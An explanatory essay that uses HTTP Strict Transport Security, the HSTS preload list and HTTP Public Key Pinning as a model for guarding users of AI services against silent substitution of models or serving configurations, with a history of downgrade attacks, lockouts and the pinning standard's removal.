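# Pinning and preload lists as a model for protecting AI users from silent model changes

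## Downgrades on the web and changed models in AI services

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) is a web standard that lets a site instruct browsers to contact it only over encrypted connections for a stated time. The browser stores the instruction and refuses any unencrypted version of the site that someone on the network later offers. Browser makers also ship a preload list of such sites with the browser, so the refusal works even on a first visit. A pin is a related stored record of the exact identity a client will accept, such as a particular cryptographic key. All of these depend on information the browser has before it connects, and on a rule that it stops if the connection does not match.

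Users of AI services face a similar problem. A company publishes safety test results for a model and sells access to it under a name, but the company or a reseller can later serve a different model under that name. The text a customer gets back does not by itself show which model wrote it. The customer's software might be able to guard against this by remembering what the company promised and refusing anything else. No standard applies HSTS to AI models, so finding out whether this would work requires looking for a counterpart to each part of the web mechanism.

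### What an encrypted connection proves

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, protects nothing by itself. The layer beneath it provides no confidentiality, no guarantee that data arrives unaltered and no secure identification of the machine at the other end, as Hodges, Jackson and Barth (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, explain. Transport Layer Security (TLS) adds all three, and HTTP sent over TLS is HTTPS. A TLS connection opens with a handshake. In version 1.2, which Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018), in *What's in a Downgrade?*, describe in detail, it runs roughly like this:

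1. The browser sends a random number, the newest TLS version it supports and a list of encryption methods in order of preference.
2. The server picks a version and a method, and sends its own random number and its certificate.
3. The server sends material for a fresh key, with a signature that only the holder of the site's private key can produce.
4. The browser replies with key material of its own, and both sides compute the same secret keys.
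5. Each side sends a code, computed with those secrets, that covers the whole exchange so far. If an outsider has altered a message, the codes should disagree and the connection should end.

The certificate is a file that ties a domain name to a public key. A certificate authority signs it, often through an intermediate company, and browser makers build the top authorities' certificates into the browser. The browser checks that the name matches the site the visitor requested, that the certificate has not expired and that the chain of signatures ends at one of these built-in certificates. The signature in step 3 shows that the server holds the matching private key.

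A website's certificate proves less than many people suppose. The common "domain validated" certificate confirms only that the site's owner controls the domain, according to the PKI Consortium (2019), an industry body for digital certificates. The stricter extended validation certificate also identifies the legal entity behind the site. But the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), which set the rules for issuing it, expressly disclaim any assurance that the entity obeys the law, deals honestly or is "safe" to do business with. The CA/Browser Forum's *EV FAQ* gives the example of a certificate for "Bob's Websites". A visitor can be sure that Bob's Websites controls the site, but can't tell from the certificate whether Bob offers something useful or a trick.

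The same limit applies to customers of an AI company. HTTPS shows that they have reached the company's servers and that nobody on the way can read or alter the traffic, but it doesn't show which model those servers run.

### How an attacker keeps a visitor on plain HTTP

In a downgrade attack, an attacker makes two parties use a weaker mode than one they both support, usually by interfering with how they agree on a mode. The best-known example on the web is SSL stripping (SSL is the older name for TLS). In *New Tricks For Defeating SSL In Practice*, Moxie Marlinspike (2009) observed that nobody types the "https" at the front of an address. People reach encrypted pages by clicking a link on an unencrypted page, or because the site redirects an unencrypted request. An attacker who controls the network between the user and the site, say on public Wi-Fi, can edit both the link and the redirect.

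Suppose a visitor types the name of a bank, and the browser requests the page over plain HTTP. The bank responds with a redirect to its HTTPS address, but the attacker's tool changes "https" to "http" before passing the response on, and records the change. When the browser follows the altered address, the tool fetches the real page from the bank over HTTPS and sends it to the visitor unencrypted. The bank receives an ordinary encrypted connection, while the browser has an ordinary unencrypted one and gives no warning because no encryption has failed. The Register's *Hacker pokes new hole in secure sockets layer* (2009) reported the tool's first demonstration, at the Black Hat security conference in Washington, and stressed that it fools both the website and the user.

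Marlinspike's slides list what he collected in 24 hours of use: 117 email accounts, 16 credit card numbers, 7 PayPal logins and more than 300 other logins. He also reports that zero people balked. He does not explain how he counted, so the zero deserves some caution, but it is believable given how browsers worked. Browsers of the time had shifted from highlighting secure pages to warning about broken ones. A downgraded page triggered no warning that might have made visitors stop, so they had to notice that a small padlock was missing.

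Alashwali and Rasmussen offer a vocabulary for taking such attacks apart. They examined fifteen published downgrades of TLS, and of protocols that use it, and described each by four features:

- **Element:** what the attacker weakens. It can be an algorithm, the protocol version or the whole TLS layer.
- **Vulnerability:** the flaw that permits it. The flaw can lie in the code, in the protocol's design or in the trust model, meaning the arrangement of parties who rely on one another.
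- **Method:** modifying a message, dropping one or injecting a new one.
- **Damage:** broken security, where a main guarantee such as secrecy fails, or weakened security, where the parties end up in a less preferred mode that nobody has yet broken.

In the Logjam attack, for instance, the element is an algorithm. The attacker edits the browser's list in step 1 to ask for a deliberately weak, 512-bit key exchange, then edits the server's reply to hide the change. The browser does not notice because the signature in step 3 does not cover the server's choice of method. The key is weak enough for the attacker to break before the check in step 5 and then forge that check. POODLE attacks the version instead. When a handshake failed for any reason, some browsers tried again with an older version of the protocol, so an attacker could force them onto a version with a known flaw by dropping the opening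 message.

SSL stripping is not among the fifteen attacks. The most similar one is an attack on email, in which someone corrupts the command that asks a mail server to switch to TLS. Many mail servers "fail open", which means that if the upgrade fails they continue in plain text instead of stopping with an error ("failing closed"). Alashwali and Rasmussen cite evidence of corrupted upgrade commands affecting more than 41,000 mail servers. They count this as a design flaw because the mail protocol never required encryption. By the same reasoning, SSL stripping also exploits a design flaw. Because a visit can begin unencrypted, an attacker can modify messages to remove the TLS layer, and the resulting damage is broken security.

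The taxonomy assumes that the weakening is done by an outsider who sits between two parties, both of whom would prefer the stronger mode. This assumption will be a problem when the second party is an AI company, which chooses its own models and so could do the weakening itself.

### How an AI service answers a request

A program that uses an AI service sends a request containing the user's text and the name of a model. The name may be a snapshot, which the provider says will stay the same, or an alias, whose target the provider can change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, requests for the alias `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`, and the alias `chat-latest` follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. `chat-latest` had new versions on four dates between May and August 2026.

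A model name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot. With some names, the customer selects something closer to a set of permissions than a model. For example, OpenAI's *Models* describes Daybreak Blue as an alias for general-purpose models "with safeguards for defensive cybersecurity work".

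A model's name refers to a set of weights, the numbers the model acquires in training. Safety tuning is further training that changes these weights so that the model declines harmful requests, among other things. A hash of the weight files, a short code that changes if any bit of the files changes, would therefore identify the model and its safety tuning together.

A pin that covered only the model would miss the serving configuration, which is everything else that shapes the answer. This includes the system prompt, the instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's words. In January 2026 OpenAI rewrote this text to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record, and the model kept its name. The configuration also includes safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect forbidden requests or harmful output. According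 to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when such a classifier flags a biology question sent to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

A router may also choose which of several models answers a question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a service whose router considered the type and difficulty of the conversation. The service switched users who had reached their usage limits to "mini" versions. The configuration also includes numerical precision and the sampling settings, which control how the program picks each next word.

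A fixed model name prevents only some changes to an AI service. Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing name, but warns in the same document that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change over time, occasionally with small differences in behaviour. "Configuration" must therefore mean something narrower than the serving configuration. This matters a good deal for safety, since classifiers and routers are among the main safeguards.

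### Silent fallback and safety claims

Silent fallback is answering with a different model or configuration from the one the user was told about, without saying so. The term applies whether or not the intent is bad, so it covers both a provider short of computing power and a reseller cheating its customers. The reseller's motive is plainer. *KBF* (2026) points out that a relay selling access to other companies' models decides where each request goes, and can profit by sending requests for a flagship model to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers the case where a service replaces only a fraction of its responses, which cannot be detected from any single response.

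Providers can also disclose a fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option under which a second model takes over when a classifier declines a request. The response then includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where one model handed over to the other. This disclosure is desirable, but it has two limitations. The label goes to the developer's program, so users see it only if the developer chooses to display it. The label is also the provider's own statement about itself, which software can act on, but a dishonest relay could put any name in the same field.

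The harder part of the definition is "the one the user was told about", because most users are told little more than a model's name. It is unclear whether a provider that lowers a model's numerical precision when demand is high has served a different model. Honest providers already run the same model in many different ways, which *API-TAIL* names as the central obstacle to catching dishonest ones. If providers make a broader promise, more changes will break it, including harmless ones.

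One way to make the promise specific is a safety claim, which states that a named model has a certain property, such as a measured refusal rate on a given test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If a user relies on the Astra figure but silently gets Sol, the share of requests on that test that get past the model's refusals rises from 8.5% to 41%, nearly five times as many.

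But that result covers only one layer of the service, the model itself. OpenAI credits the result to new training techniques, and in the running service it adds classifiers and monitoring on top of the model. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky, so two customers using the same model name may see different behaviour. In the same announcement, OpenAI compares whether the models would attack surrounding systems during a test, but warns that this comparison describes the models without cyber safeguards and not normal production use. For software to enforce a safety claim, the claim would have to specify the model, the serving configuration and the test. Published claims seldom give all three in machine-readable form.

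### Which parts have a counterpart

Some parts of the comparison between the web and AI services work easily, but others don't, and the attacker is the hardest to match. HSTS protects a site and its visitor, who want the same thing, from an outsider. In an AI service, the party able to switch the model is normally the provider or the relay, at the far end of the encrypted connection. In Alashwali and Rasmussen's terms, this looks most like a flaw in the trust model, though they were not considering cases of this kind.

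"Weaker" is also harder to define for AI models than for web connections. For a visitor to a bank's website, plain HTTP is worse than HTTPS in every respect that matters here, but a less capable model can be the safer choice. Anthropic transfers biology questions from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5 for safety, and a client that rejected every model other than the one named would block that transfer too.

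| On the web | Candidate in an AI service | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Model service, run by the developer or a reseller | Whether the user knows who actually runs the model |
| Domain name | Model name in the request | Whether the name is a snapshot or an alias |
| HTTPS | The safety-tuned version in its stated serving configuration | Whether anyone can state that version exactly enough to check it |
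| Plain HTTP | Another model, or the same one with fewer safeguards | Whether "weaker" has a clear meaning |
| Browser | App or API client (the program that sends the request) | Whether the client receives anything it could base a refusal on |
| Certificate and handshake signature | ? | What could prove which weights and configuration produced an answer |
| Certificate authority | ? | Who could vouch for a model, and for which of its properties |
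| Attacker on the network | Provider, reseller or a fault in routing | Whether a defence against outsiders works against the service itself |
| Stored HSTS rule | Pin on a model name or on a hash of the weights | Whether refusing does more good than harm |
| Preload list | Public list of models and their safety claims | Who would keep it, and how entries would change |

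## How a browser remembers and refuses: HSTS and its preload list

In the SSL stripping example, the bank already offered HTTPS, but the visitor's browser had no record of this when it sent its first request. HSTS gives the browser that record in advance. RFC 6797 (Hodges et al.), an internet standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the mechanism.

### The rule a site sends

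A site switches HSTS on by adding one line to its response headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page:

`Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000; includeSubDomains`

The required `max-age` directive sets how many seconds the browser must use HTTPS for the site, counted from when the response arrives. The value above is one year. The optional `includeSubDomains` directive extends the rule to all of the site's subdomains, so a rule from example.com also covers mail.example.com.

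The optional part helps protect login cookies. Many sites keep a user logged in with a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with each request, and some cookies go to all of a site's subdomains. An attacker can invent a subdomain, direct it to their own server and get the victim's browser to request it. Without a rule for that name, the browser shows an ordinary certificate warning, and the attacker receives the cookie if the user clicks past it. If the parent site's rule covers subdomains, the browser ends the connection instead.

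Browsers must ignore the header when it arrives over plain HTTP, or over an HTTPS connection with any certificate problem. Otherwise an attacker on the network could add the header to the pages of a site that has no HTTPS, and the visitor's browser would refuse to open that site until the rule expired. The attacker could also cancel an existing rule by sending `max-age=0`. Because of this restriction, only someone who holds a valid certificate for a site can create, change or cancel its rule.

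### What the browser does with it

The browser keeps a store of known HSTS hosts. Each entry consists of a domain name, an expiry time and a note of whether the rule covers subdomains. The browser then handles addresses as follows:

1. Before it loads any `http` address, whether the user typed it, clicked on it or arrived through a redirect, it compares the domain name with the store.
2. If it finds the name itself, or a parent domain whose rule covers subdomains, it replaces `http` with `https`.
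3. It connects over HTTPS. If anything at all is wrong with the secure connection, even a fault that would normally lead only to a warning, it ends the connection.
4. If the response includes a new HSTS header, it updates the entry. If the header is missing, it keeps the old entry until that expires.

The replacement in step 2 happens inside the browser. http.dev's *HTTP Strict Transport Security* explains that, for sites on the preload list, the browser generates the redirect itself and sends no HTTP request to the server. The returning bank customer's typed address therefore becomes an HTTPS address before anything leaves the laptop, and the stripping tool gets no unencrypted redirect to edit. The attacker can still block the encrypted connection, but then the customer sees an error and sends no password.

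Step 3 deals with what the attacker would try next, answering the HTTPS request with a false certificate. Browsers normally let people click through certificate warnings, and many people do. For a site with an HSTS rule, Hodges and colleagues recommend "no user recourse", meaning the browser should show something like a server error, with no button for continuing. The user can only wait and try again. A stored rule is therefore much stricter than a preference for HTTPS. But a site's own mistakes, such as an expired certificate, also lock out every visitor whose browser has stored the rule.

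To drop HSTS, a site sends `max-age=0` over a valid HTTPS connection, and the browser deletes the entry. The newest header always replaces the older one. The designers chose this because a site might accidentally send a rule that lasts several years or covers subdomains without HTTPS. If the site could not correct the mistake with another header, its users would have to repair their browsers by hand. But the correction has to arrive over HTTPS, so a site that can no longer serve HTTPS has to wait for its rule to expire in each browser.

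### How long the protection lasts

Each successful HTTPS visit restarts the countdown. The stored rule protects the next visit only if that visit comes before `max-age` runs out. Suppose a site sets `max-age` to 2,592,000 seconds (30 days) and someone visits every 45 days. The browser stores the rule on day 0 and deletes it on day 30. If the visitor types the address without "https" on day 45, an attacker can keep the connection on unencrypted HTTP. If there is no attacker, the browser stores the rule again but deletes it on day 75, before the next visit on day 90. This person is unprotected on every return visit, even though the site and the browser both support HSTS.

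Real visits are less regular. As a rough model, suppose they come at random with an average gap of 45 days. The chance that a gap is longer than `max-age` is then e^(−`max-age`/45), with `max-age` in days, which is about 51% for a 30-day rule.

| `max-age` | Where the value appears | Exposed return visits, exactly every 45 days | Exposed return visits, at random every 45 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|
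| 30 days | Last trial stage recommended to new HSTS sites | All | 51% |
| 90 days | Example in RFC 6797 | None | 14% |
| 18 weeks | Preload list's minimum before October 2017 | None | 6% |
| 1 year | Preload list's minimum since then | None | 0.03% |

An exposed visit can be attacked only if an attacker is on the network at that moment, and a bookmark that begins with "https" is safe in any case. But an attacker who strips HTTPS from an exposed visit also keeps the new header from reaching the browser, so the next visit is exposed too, whatever `max-age` the site uses.

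Most sites that use HSTS set a long period. For *Top 1 Million Analysis*, Helme (2026) requested the million most popular sites in June 2026 and got responses from 819,002. Of these, 252,846 sent an HSTS header, and 69.2% of those headers set a period of at least a year. Missing headers are a larger gap than short periods. Helme counted 658,038 sites that redirect visitors from HTTP to HTTPS, the step that SSL stripping attacks, and at least 405,000 of them don't send the header that would protect returning visitors.

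### Known weaknesses

HSTS is a form of trust on first use, in which a client accepts what it sees at first contact and refuses later departures from it. Any such scheme is weakest at first contact. An attacker who is present then can strip encryption from the connection before the browser has stored the site's rule. HSTS limits the damage somewhat, because the attacker can block the true rule but can't add a false one without a valid certificate.

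Private browsing makes the problem worse. Robert Alexander (2023), writing for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, points out that private windows discard their HSTS rules when the user closes them. If someone always visits a site in a private window, the browser treats each new session as a first visit.

An attacker can also move a computer's clock past an entry's expiry time, which makes the browser delete the entry. Many computers set their clocks from the network without strong protection against tampering. Hodges and colleagues acknowledge this attack but leave the defence to others.

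The remaining weakness concerns privacy. A tracking company that controls 32 domains can switch HSTS on for a different subset of them for each visitor. When the same person later opens a page on another site, the page requests an image from each of the 32 domains over plain HTTP. The browser changes the request to HTTPS for each domain that has a stored HSTS rule, and the company identifies the visitor from the pattern. With 32 yes-or-no answers, it can tell more than four billion browsers apart. Sophos quotes a developer of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, who reported that trackers had begun to use this method against Safari users.

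Browser makers responded by limiting when a browser stores or applies a rule. WebKit's *Protecting Against HSTS Abuse* describes restrictions that force a tracker to send the visitor through each domain in turn, which would be noticeably slow with 32 or more domains. Firefox ignores HSTS headers from third parties. In *Intent to Ship*, Bingler (2025) proposed that Chrome apply HSTS only to pages the user navigates to, not to the images and other items those pages load. Any client that stores a different rule for each service it contacts could face a similar problem, because the stored rules partly reveal which services the user has contacted.

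### The preload list

The preload list remedies the first-visit problem. RFC 6797 briefly mentions the idea and compares it to the root certificates built into browsers. Chrome had such a list by 2012, and in November of that year Mozilla's *Preloading HSTS* (2012) announced one for Firefox. Mozilla contacted every site on Chrome's list and kept those that returned a valid HSTS header with a duration of at least 18 weeks.

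Chrome's maintainers still run the main list, and they publish the conditions for joining on the list's own site. An applicant must:

- have a valid certificate;
- redirect plain HTTP requests to HTTPS on the same host, if it answers them at all;
- offer HTTPS on every subdomain, including internal ones that the public cannot reach;
- send an HSTS header with a `max-age` of at least one year, `includeSubDomains` and the extra word `preload`.

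The owner then submits the domain through a form. According to the list's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the maintainers test each site again before adding it and update the list with each Chrome release, about every four weeks. They ask for no proof of identity beyond the certificate and the header, which is reasonable because anyone who can send a valid header from the site can already impose the same rule on all its visitors.

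A program can run these tests from outside the site in a few seconds, and nobody has to judge whether the site is honest or well run. A small team can therefore keep a list of around a hundred thousand names.

The condition about subdomains causes the most trouble. A large organisation may not know all of its subdomains, or may depend on machines it cannot upgrade. Alexander found in 2023 that only eight of the twenty most visited domains were on the list. Google runs the list, but its main domain was absent because some services on its subdomains were not ready. text/plain's *HSTS Preload and Subdomains* (2018) gives the example of a company whose marketing emails depend on an outside provider. If the provider's servers do not support HTTPS, every request to the company's subdomains on those servers fails, and the company may have to find a new provider.

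Some site owners joined the preload list by accident, because web hosting guides recommended a header that already contained `preload` and administrators copied it. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, recorded owners' reasons for leaving in a batch of removals. One owner had added `preload` while testing a configuration and never meant to apply. Another had followed the advice of a security-testing site and then lost access to some internal machines that could not be updated.

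To remove a site from the preload list, its owner takes `preload` out of the header and fills in a removal form, but the change takes 6 to 12 weeks to reach most Chrome users and can take longer in other browsers. In the meantime, the site can send `max-age=0`. Mozilla designed Firefox to store this as a "knockout" entry, which overrides the list in that one browser. The header has to arrive over HTTPS, though, so this doesn't work on a subdomain without HTTPS. The maintainers advise owners of broken sites to get HTTPS working, which is usually faster than waiting for removal.

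### Growth and pruning

According to *Four years of HSTS preloading*, the preload list held fewer than 1,000 domains in August 2014, most of them Google's, and more than 40,000 four years later. By early 2023 it took up more than 1 MB in every copy of Chrome and more than 20 MB in the source code.

Sites were supposed to keep meeting the conditions after they joined, but for years nobody enforced this. In March 2023, a Chrome engineer announced a clean-up. *HSTS preload list pruning* (DeBlasio, 2023) set out a cautious plan, under which Chrome would remove a site only if it failed the tests at least twice, at least two weeks apart and from at least two places on the network. Sites that had joined under the 18-week minimum had to meet only that older condition. The removals took effect in April, and *FYI* (DeBlasio, 2023) reported that they cut the list by almost half.

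The clean-up was fairly safe because, as DeBlasio noted, a site mistakenly dropped from the list keeps working and loses only some protection against downgrades. A mistaken addition can make a site unreachable for months, which is why the maintainers test a site twice before adding it and warn owners so insistently.

Most of the removed names were no longer registered. Alexander counted 82,000 removals on one day, and 84% of the `.com` names he sampled from them had no registered owner. He found 120,699 entries remaining and expected the list to start growing again, but it has since shrunk. *HSTS and preload in 2026* (2026) reports 94,628 entries on 27 August 2026. All but 250 of these cover subdomains, and about 5,000 cover whole domain zones in which many owners register names, so the list protects far more sites than it has entries.

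Chrome and Firefox also use different preload lists. Mozilla builds Firefox's list from Chrome's but drops sites that are online and no longer send the HSTS header. In 2023 Alexander found that the two lists differed by several thousand domains, so a site owner who had checked Chrome's list could wrongly assume that Firefox users had the same protection.

### Why the maintainers no longer recommend preloading

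The list's own site now says, "While HSTS is recommended, HSTS preloading is not recommended." The maintainers explain that browsers such as Chrome and Safari now try HTTPS first for every site, even those without an HSTS rule. Preloading helps only when an active attacker makes this attempt fail, and the maintainers call the extra benefit minimal.

HSTS was designed to protect against active attackers. Automatic upgrades to HTTPS don't give the same protection, because an upgrade that fails "silently falls back to HTTP", according to a comment in Chromium's source code. Someone on the café's Wi-Fi can block the encrypted connection and wait for the browser to try the unencrypted one. A browser with an HSTS rule for the site refuses to fall back to HTTP. For sites that send the header, preloading therefore matters when the browser has no current rule and an attacker blocks HTTPS. This case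 is narrow, but a bank might still care about it.

In October 2026 Chrome narrowed it further. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that Chrome now asks every user for permission before making an insecure connection to a public site. Until then Chrome had marked such pages "Not Secure" in the address bar, but users often overlooked the label, and it appeared only after the browser had sent and received data unprotected. The label never appeared during a quick redirect from HTTP to HTTPS, which is where SSL stripping begins.

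Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that Chrome asks for permission on the first visit to an insecure site, and again only if the user has stayed away for at least two weeks. It makes an exception for local addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, which cannot get an ordinary certificate. In a given week, nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning.

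That last figure explains the timing. Thompson, Acer and colleagues report in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that only about 30–45% of Chrome page loads used HTTPS in 2015. A browser that warned about every insecure connection would have interrupted more than half of all page loads, and people would have turned the warnings off or learned to click through them. By around 2020 the share had reached 95–99%, where it has mostly stayed. Excluding local addresses, plain HTTP still accounted for about 3% of page loads on Linux in 2025, 2% on Windows and less than 1% on Android and Mac. In a trial, the typical user saw less than one warning a week.

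A list of secure sites is valuable because it overrides the browser's default. When most sites lacked HTTPS, the browser had to accept plain HTTP by default, and each entry made it require HTTPS for a site where it otherwise wouldn't have. When nearly all sites have HTTPS, the browser can use HTTPS by default and treat the few remaining sites as exceptions. An entry then mostly repeats the default, but the list takes just as much work to maintain and carries the same risk of making a forgotten subdomain unreachable.

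Under the new default, users can still click through Chrome's warning, so an attacker who blocks HTTPS may succeed if they do. Preloading a site removes that option, as does a stored HSTS rule. Alexander argued similarly in 2023 that preloading gave full coverage and other measures only partial coverage. But he also predicted that HTTPS-only settings would make the list less important, and the maintainers' advice suggests that he was right.

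A list like this is therefore most useful during a transition, when the strong mode exists but a client cannot yet count on it. AI is nowhere near the point where every service makes a checkable promise about its model, so the web list's decline isn't in itself a reason to reject a list for models.

### Three features that made it work

Apart from the expiry time and the note about subdomains, an HSTS entry records only that a site always uses HTTPS. It doesn't specify a certificate, a key or a version of TLS, so the site can renew its certificate, replace its key or move to another hosting company without breaking the rule. Key pinning, which stored particular keys, did not allow this. Small entries also helped the list fit inside a browser. From Alexander's counts, there were roughly 200,000 entries before the 2023 clean-up, which works out at little more than five bytes each. A pin on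 an AI model would have to identify one exact version among many, and the provider might replace that version within months.

HSTS also always prefers HTTPS to HTTP. The browser doesn't need to weigh one against the other, because for the visitor a page over HTTPS is at least as good as the same page over HTTP. Any harm from HSTS comes from a site having no working HTTPS, not from plain HTTP being the safer choice. Newer versions of TLS have made the old rules more valuable, since "use HTTPS" now leads to a better connection than it did in 2012. AI models have no such fixed ranking, as Anthropic's handling of biology questions shows.

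Finally, the site makes the promise, but the browser enforces it, and Hodges and colleagues note that sites typically control neither the type nor the version of browser that people use. This separation protects visitors from some of the site's own mistakes as well as from attackers. If a careless developer leaves an `http` link on a bank's login page, the browser changes it to `https` anyway. RFC 6797 lists "imperfect web developers" among the threats it addresses.

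HSTS does not protect visitors if a site's operator decides to stop requiring HTTPS, because the operator can cancel the rule at any time with `max-age=0`. An equivalent mechanism for an AI service would catch an accidental fallback to another model, but not a deliberate replacement by a provider that first withdrew its promise to serve the original. At best, a client could detect the withdrawal and tell the user.

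The separation is also less common in AI services. Many people use a model through the provider's own app, so the same company would make the promise and enforce it. Developers who connect their own programs do control the client, but they can't rely on existing HTTP software to remember the promise. When Alexander looked in 2023, 98.5% of browsers in use supported HSTS, but libcurl was the only HTTP request library in which he found any support.

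## Key pinning and why browsers gave it up

A browser with an HSTS rule for a site insists on HTTPS, but it accepts any certificate it would normally trust. As Ristic (2016) explains in *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning dead?*, browsers trust hundreds of certificate authorities, and each can issue a certificate for any website without the owner's permission. An attacker who deceives or breaks into one authority can get a certificate in the bank's name. The returning customer's browser then makes a valid HTTPS connection to the attacker.

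Key pinning closes this gap by storing in the browser which keys a site uses. Google introduced it by building its own sites' keys into Chrome. According to Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017), these pins helped expose the 2011 attack on the certificate authority DigiNotar and a certificate that TURKTRUST, another authority, mistakenly issued in 2012. Kranch and Bonneau, in *Upgrading HTTPS in Mid-Air*, credit Chrome's pins with revealing most of the certificate authority failures that became known in those years.

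Adding pins to a browser by hand was too slow for the whole web, so HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) let any site set its own pins. Three Google engineers, Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), defined it as an internet standard in RFC 7469, *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*.

### What the browser stores and checks

As with HSTS, the site sends a header. Here it is with the two hashes replaced by letters:

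`Public-Key-Pins: max-age=5184000; pin-sha256="A"; pin-sha256="B"`

Each pin is a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of a public key, which can belong to the site or to any authority above it in the chain of signatures. The designers hashed the key rather than the whole certificate so that a site could renew its certificate with the same key without changing its pins.

The browser stores the pins only if three conditions hold:

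1. The header arrives over an HTTPS connection without errors.
2. At least one pin matches a key in the chain the site is using.
3. At least one pin matches no key in that chain. This is the backup pin, normally for a spare key that the owner keeps offline.

On later visits, the browser hashes every public key in the site's certificate chain before it sends a request, and compares the results with the stored pins. Only if none match does it end the connection, and it then gives the user no way to continue. Browsers may skip the check for certificate authorities that the user or an employer has added to the computer.

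Here too, `max-age` counts from the most recent visit. Evans and colleagues suggest that browsers cap it at about 60 days, the value shown above, but leave the choice to browser makers.

### A site that loses both keys

Suppose the bank pins its own key A and a backup key B for 60 days, and keeps both on one server. On day 100 a disk fails and destroys them. The bank quickly gets a valid certificate for a new key, C, and first-time visitors connect normally because their browsers have no pins.

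A customer who last visited on day 99 still has pins for keys A and B. The browser hashes key C, finds no match and refuses to connect until the pins expire on day 159. Someone who last visited on day 50 can return on day 110. The bank can't cancel the pins with `max-age=0`, because the browser accepts that header only over a connection that passes the existing pins. Kranch and Bonneau identify this as the main difference in risk between pinning and HSTS, which a site can undo with any certificate the browser accepts.

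In the rough model from the HSTS example, where customers visit at random every 45 days on average, about 74% of them have unexpired pins when the disk fails. With a `max-age` of one year, almost all of them do. A longer `max-age` protects more return visits from attackers but also locks out more visitors when the site makes a mistake.

A site can lock out its visitors without losing any keys. Biilmann's *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* describes how Smashing Magazine, a website for web designers, became unavailable to most of its visitors from 21 to 25 October 2016. The site had set three pins for one year. When its certificate was about to expire, the staff created a new one with a new key, put that key's hash in the header and switched over at once. Returning browsers still had the old pins, and the new key matched none of them. The staff could not switch back because the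 old certificate had expired.

To change keys safely, a site announces the new pin while still using the old key, and switches only when every browser's older pins have been updated or have expired. With a one-year `max-age`, the site has to plan the change a year ahead.

### Which key to pin

Evans and colleagues explain that a more precise pin leaves a site less free to change its keys. As a compromise, they suggest pinning a certificate authority's key. The site can then replace its own key at any time, and only one or two authorities, rather than hundreds, could issue a false certificate that browsers would accept.

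Netcraft's *Secure websites shun HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2016) examined three early users that had made different choices. GitHub pinned the root keys of two authorities for only five minutes. A mistake would have locked users out for five minutes at most, but the pins didn't protect anyone who had been away for longer than that. Mozilla pinned two keys of a single authority for 15 days on its support site. The image library Pixabay pinned two keys of its own for a year, which gave it the strongest protection of the three but meant that a mistake could lock users out for up to a year.

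| What the client remembers | False certificates it still accepts | Legitimate changes it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| That the site uses HTTPS (HSTS) | Any from a trusted authority | Dropping HTTPS |
| An authority's root key | Any issued under that root | Moving to a different root |
| An intermediate authority's key | Any issued under that intermediate | Moving to a different intermediate, even at the same authority |
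| The site's own key | Only one for that same key, useless without the private key | Replacing the key |
| The exact certificate (not possible in HPKP) | None | Every renewal |

In general, the more exact the remembered identity, the more often it blocks legitimate changes. A hash of a model's weights would belong near the bottom of this table.

### Hostile pins

HPKP also endangered sites that never used it. An attacker who broke into a site's server could add a pin header for keys that only the attacker held, then install a certificate for one of those keys so that visitors noticed nothing. When the owner regained control and restored the original certificate, every browser that had stored the attacker's pins would refuse it. The attacker could then demand money for the keys. Security researchers presented this scheme at the DEF CON conference in 2016 under the name RansomPKP.

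An attacker who gets a false certificate elsewhere can do the same to any visitors they intercept. The standard's main defence is the limit on `max-age`, so the owner may still have to wait 60 days. Ristic thought it ironic that few sites would use HPKP while attackers could use it against millions of small sites whose owners had never heard of it.

No confirmed case, or even a rumour of one, had reached Chrome's developers by October 2017. Accidental lockouts were the better-documented danger.

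### Why Chrome removed it

Few sites took the risk of using HPKP. In March 2016 Netcraft found fewer than 4,100 certificates in use with the header, or 0.09% of those in its survey. More than a quarter of these had faulty pins that browsers ignored, leaving fewer than 3,000. That August, Scott Helme found HPKP on 375 of the million most popular sites, against about 30,000 with HSTS. But *Measuring Rapid Growth HSTS and HPKP Deployments* reported that deployment of the two headers had grown about tenfold since a 2015 study. Helme had written guides and tools for HPKP but later abandoned it over lockouts and ransom, as he explains in *I'm giving up on HPKP*.

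Sites that used pins could still be vulnerable. Kranch and Bonneau looked at nine organisations other than Google whose pins came built into browsers. Five of them loaded scripts or similar content from addresses without pins, so an attacker with a false certificate for one of those addresses could steal data from the page.

In October 2017 Chris Palmer, one of the standard's three designers, proposed removing HPKP from Chrome. *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (Palmer, 2017) mentions low adoption and the risk of lockouts and hostile pins. The most interesting reason is that a site has no reliable way to choose pins that will work for every visitor. Browser and operating system makers decide which authorities to trust, the authorities decide which intermediate keys to sign with, and two browsers can build different chains for the same certificate. A site that pins an authority's key therefore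 depends on decisions that other companies make without consulting it.

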